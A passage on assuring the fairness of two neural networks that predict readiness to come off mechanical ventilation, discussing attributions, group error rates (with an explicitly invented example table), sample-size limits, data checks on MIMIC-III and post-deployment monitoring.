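Attributions support the CNN most strongly on clinical inputs, because it relied more than the DNN on the depth of breaths and the ventilator's mode. They also suggest that the CNN makes less use of gender, but the reruns would test that directly. For age, the reruns would need to cover a range of values.

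The error rates could reverse the preference. A network can miss patients who are ready, which keeps them on the ventilator too long, or call patients ready too early, which can be dangerous. Suppose a larger evaluation gave these invented results for the first kind of error:

| | CNN | DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ready men missed | 10% | 13% |
| Ready women missed | 18% | 14% |

The CNN now looks less fair, despite its near-zero attribution to gender. This could be because a breath that is shallow for a large man can be normal for a small woman, so a network that ignores gender might underestimate how well women are breathing. The DNN's larger attribution to gender might reflect a useful correction for this difference. The regulator would still need to compare how often each network classified men and women as ready too early, since a network could miss fewer women who are ready by classifying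 more women as ready.

The existing evaluation dataset may be too small to settle this. If it included 23 ready patients from an ethnic minority and the network missed 3 of them, the estimated error rate would be 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 34%. The hospital would need about 170 such patients to estimate a rate like this to within 5 percentage points. Until it has that many, the argument should list the comparison as unresolved, not as evidence of equal treatment.

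A gap could have several causes. The CNN might analyze women's breathing incorrectly, in which case the developers should change the network. Doctors might have waited longer to take women off ventilators, so the records wrongly describe some women as not ready. Or the women in the data might have had conditions that made readiness harder to predict. Breath depth could have a large attribution in all three cases. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to compare the recorded outcomes with independent clinical assessments and decide which differences between patients matter medically.

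Data checks have to come before using explanations in an audit or assurance argument. The MIMIC-III records come from one hospital in Boston, so a hospital elsewhere would need to check whether its own patients and practices are similar. It would also need enough reliable information on ethnicity to compare groups.

Monitoring is also difficult because the network's advice affects the evidence. If staff accept a prediction that a patient is not ready, no one finds out whether the patient could have managed without the ventilator. A bank has the same problem with applicants it refuses. The hospital could have clinicians independently assess some patients whom the network classifies as unready, then compare the missed cases by group. Kaas and colleagues warn against simply leaving the monitoring to clinicians, who may lack the time or an overall view of performance. The assurance case should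 name who is responsible for monitoring and state in advance how large a gap between groups would lead the hospital to suspend the system.

Based on the published evidence, a regulator could at least provisionally accept the sub-claim about clinically sensible inputs for the CNN, but not the top claim for either network. It would be most useful for the regulator to request next both networks' errors by gender, age and ethnicity, with the number of patients in each group.
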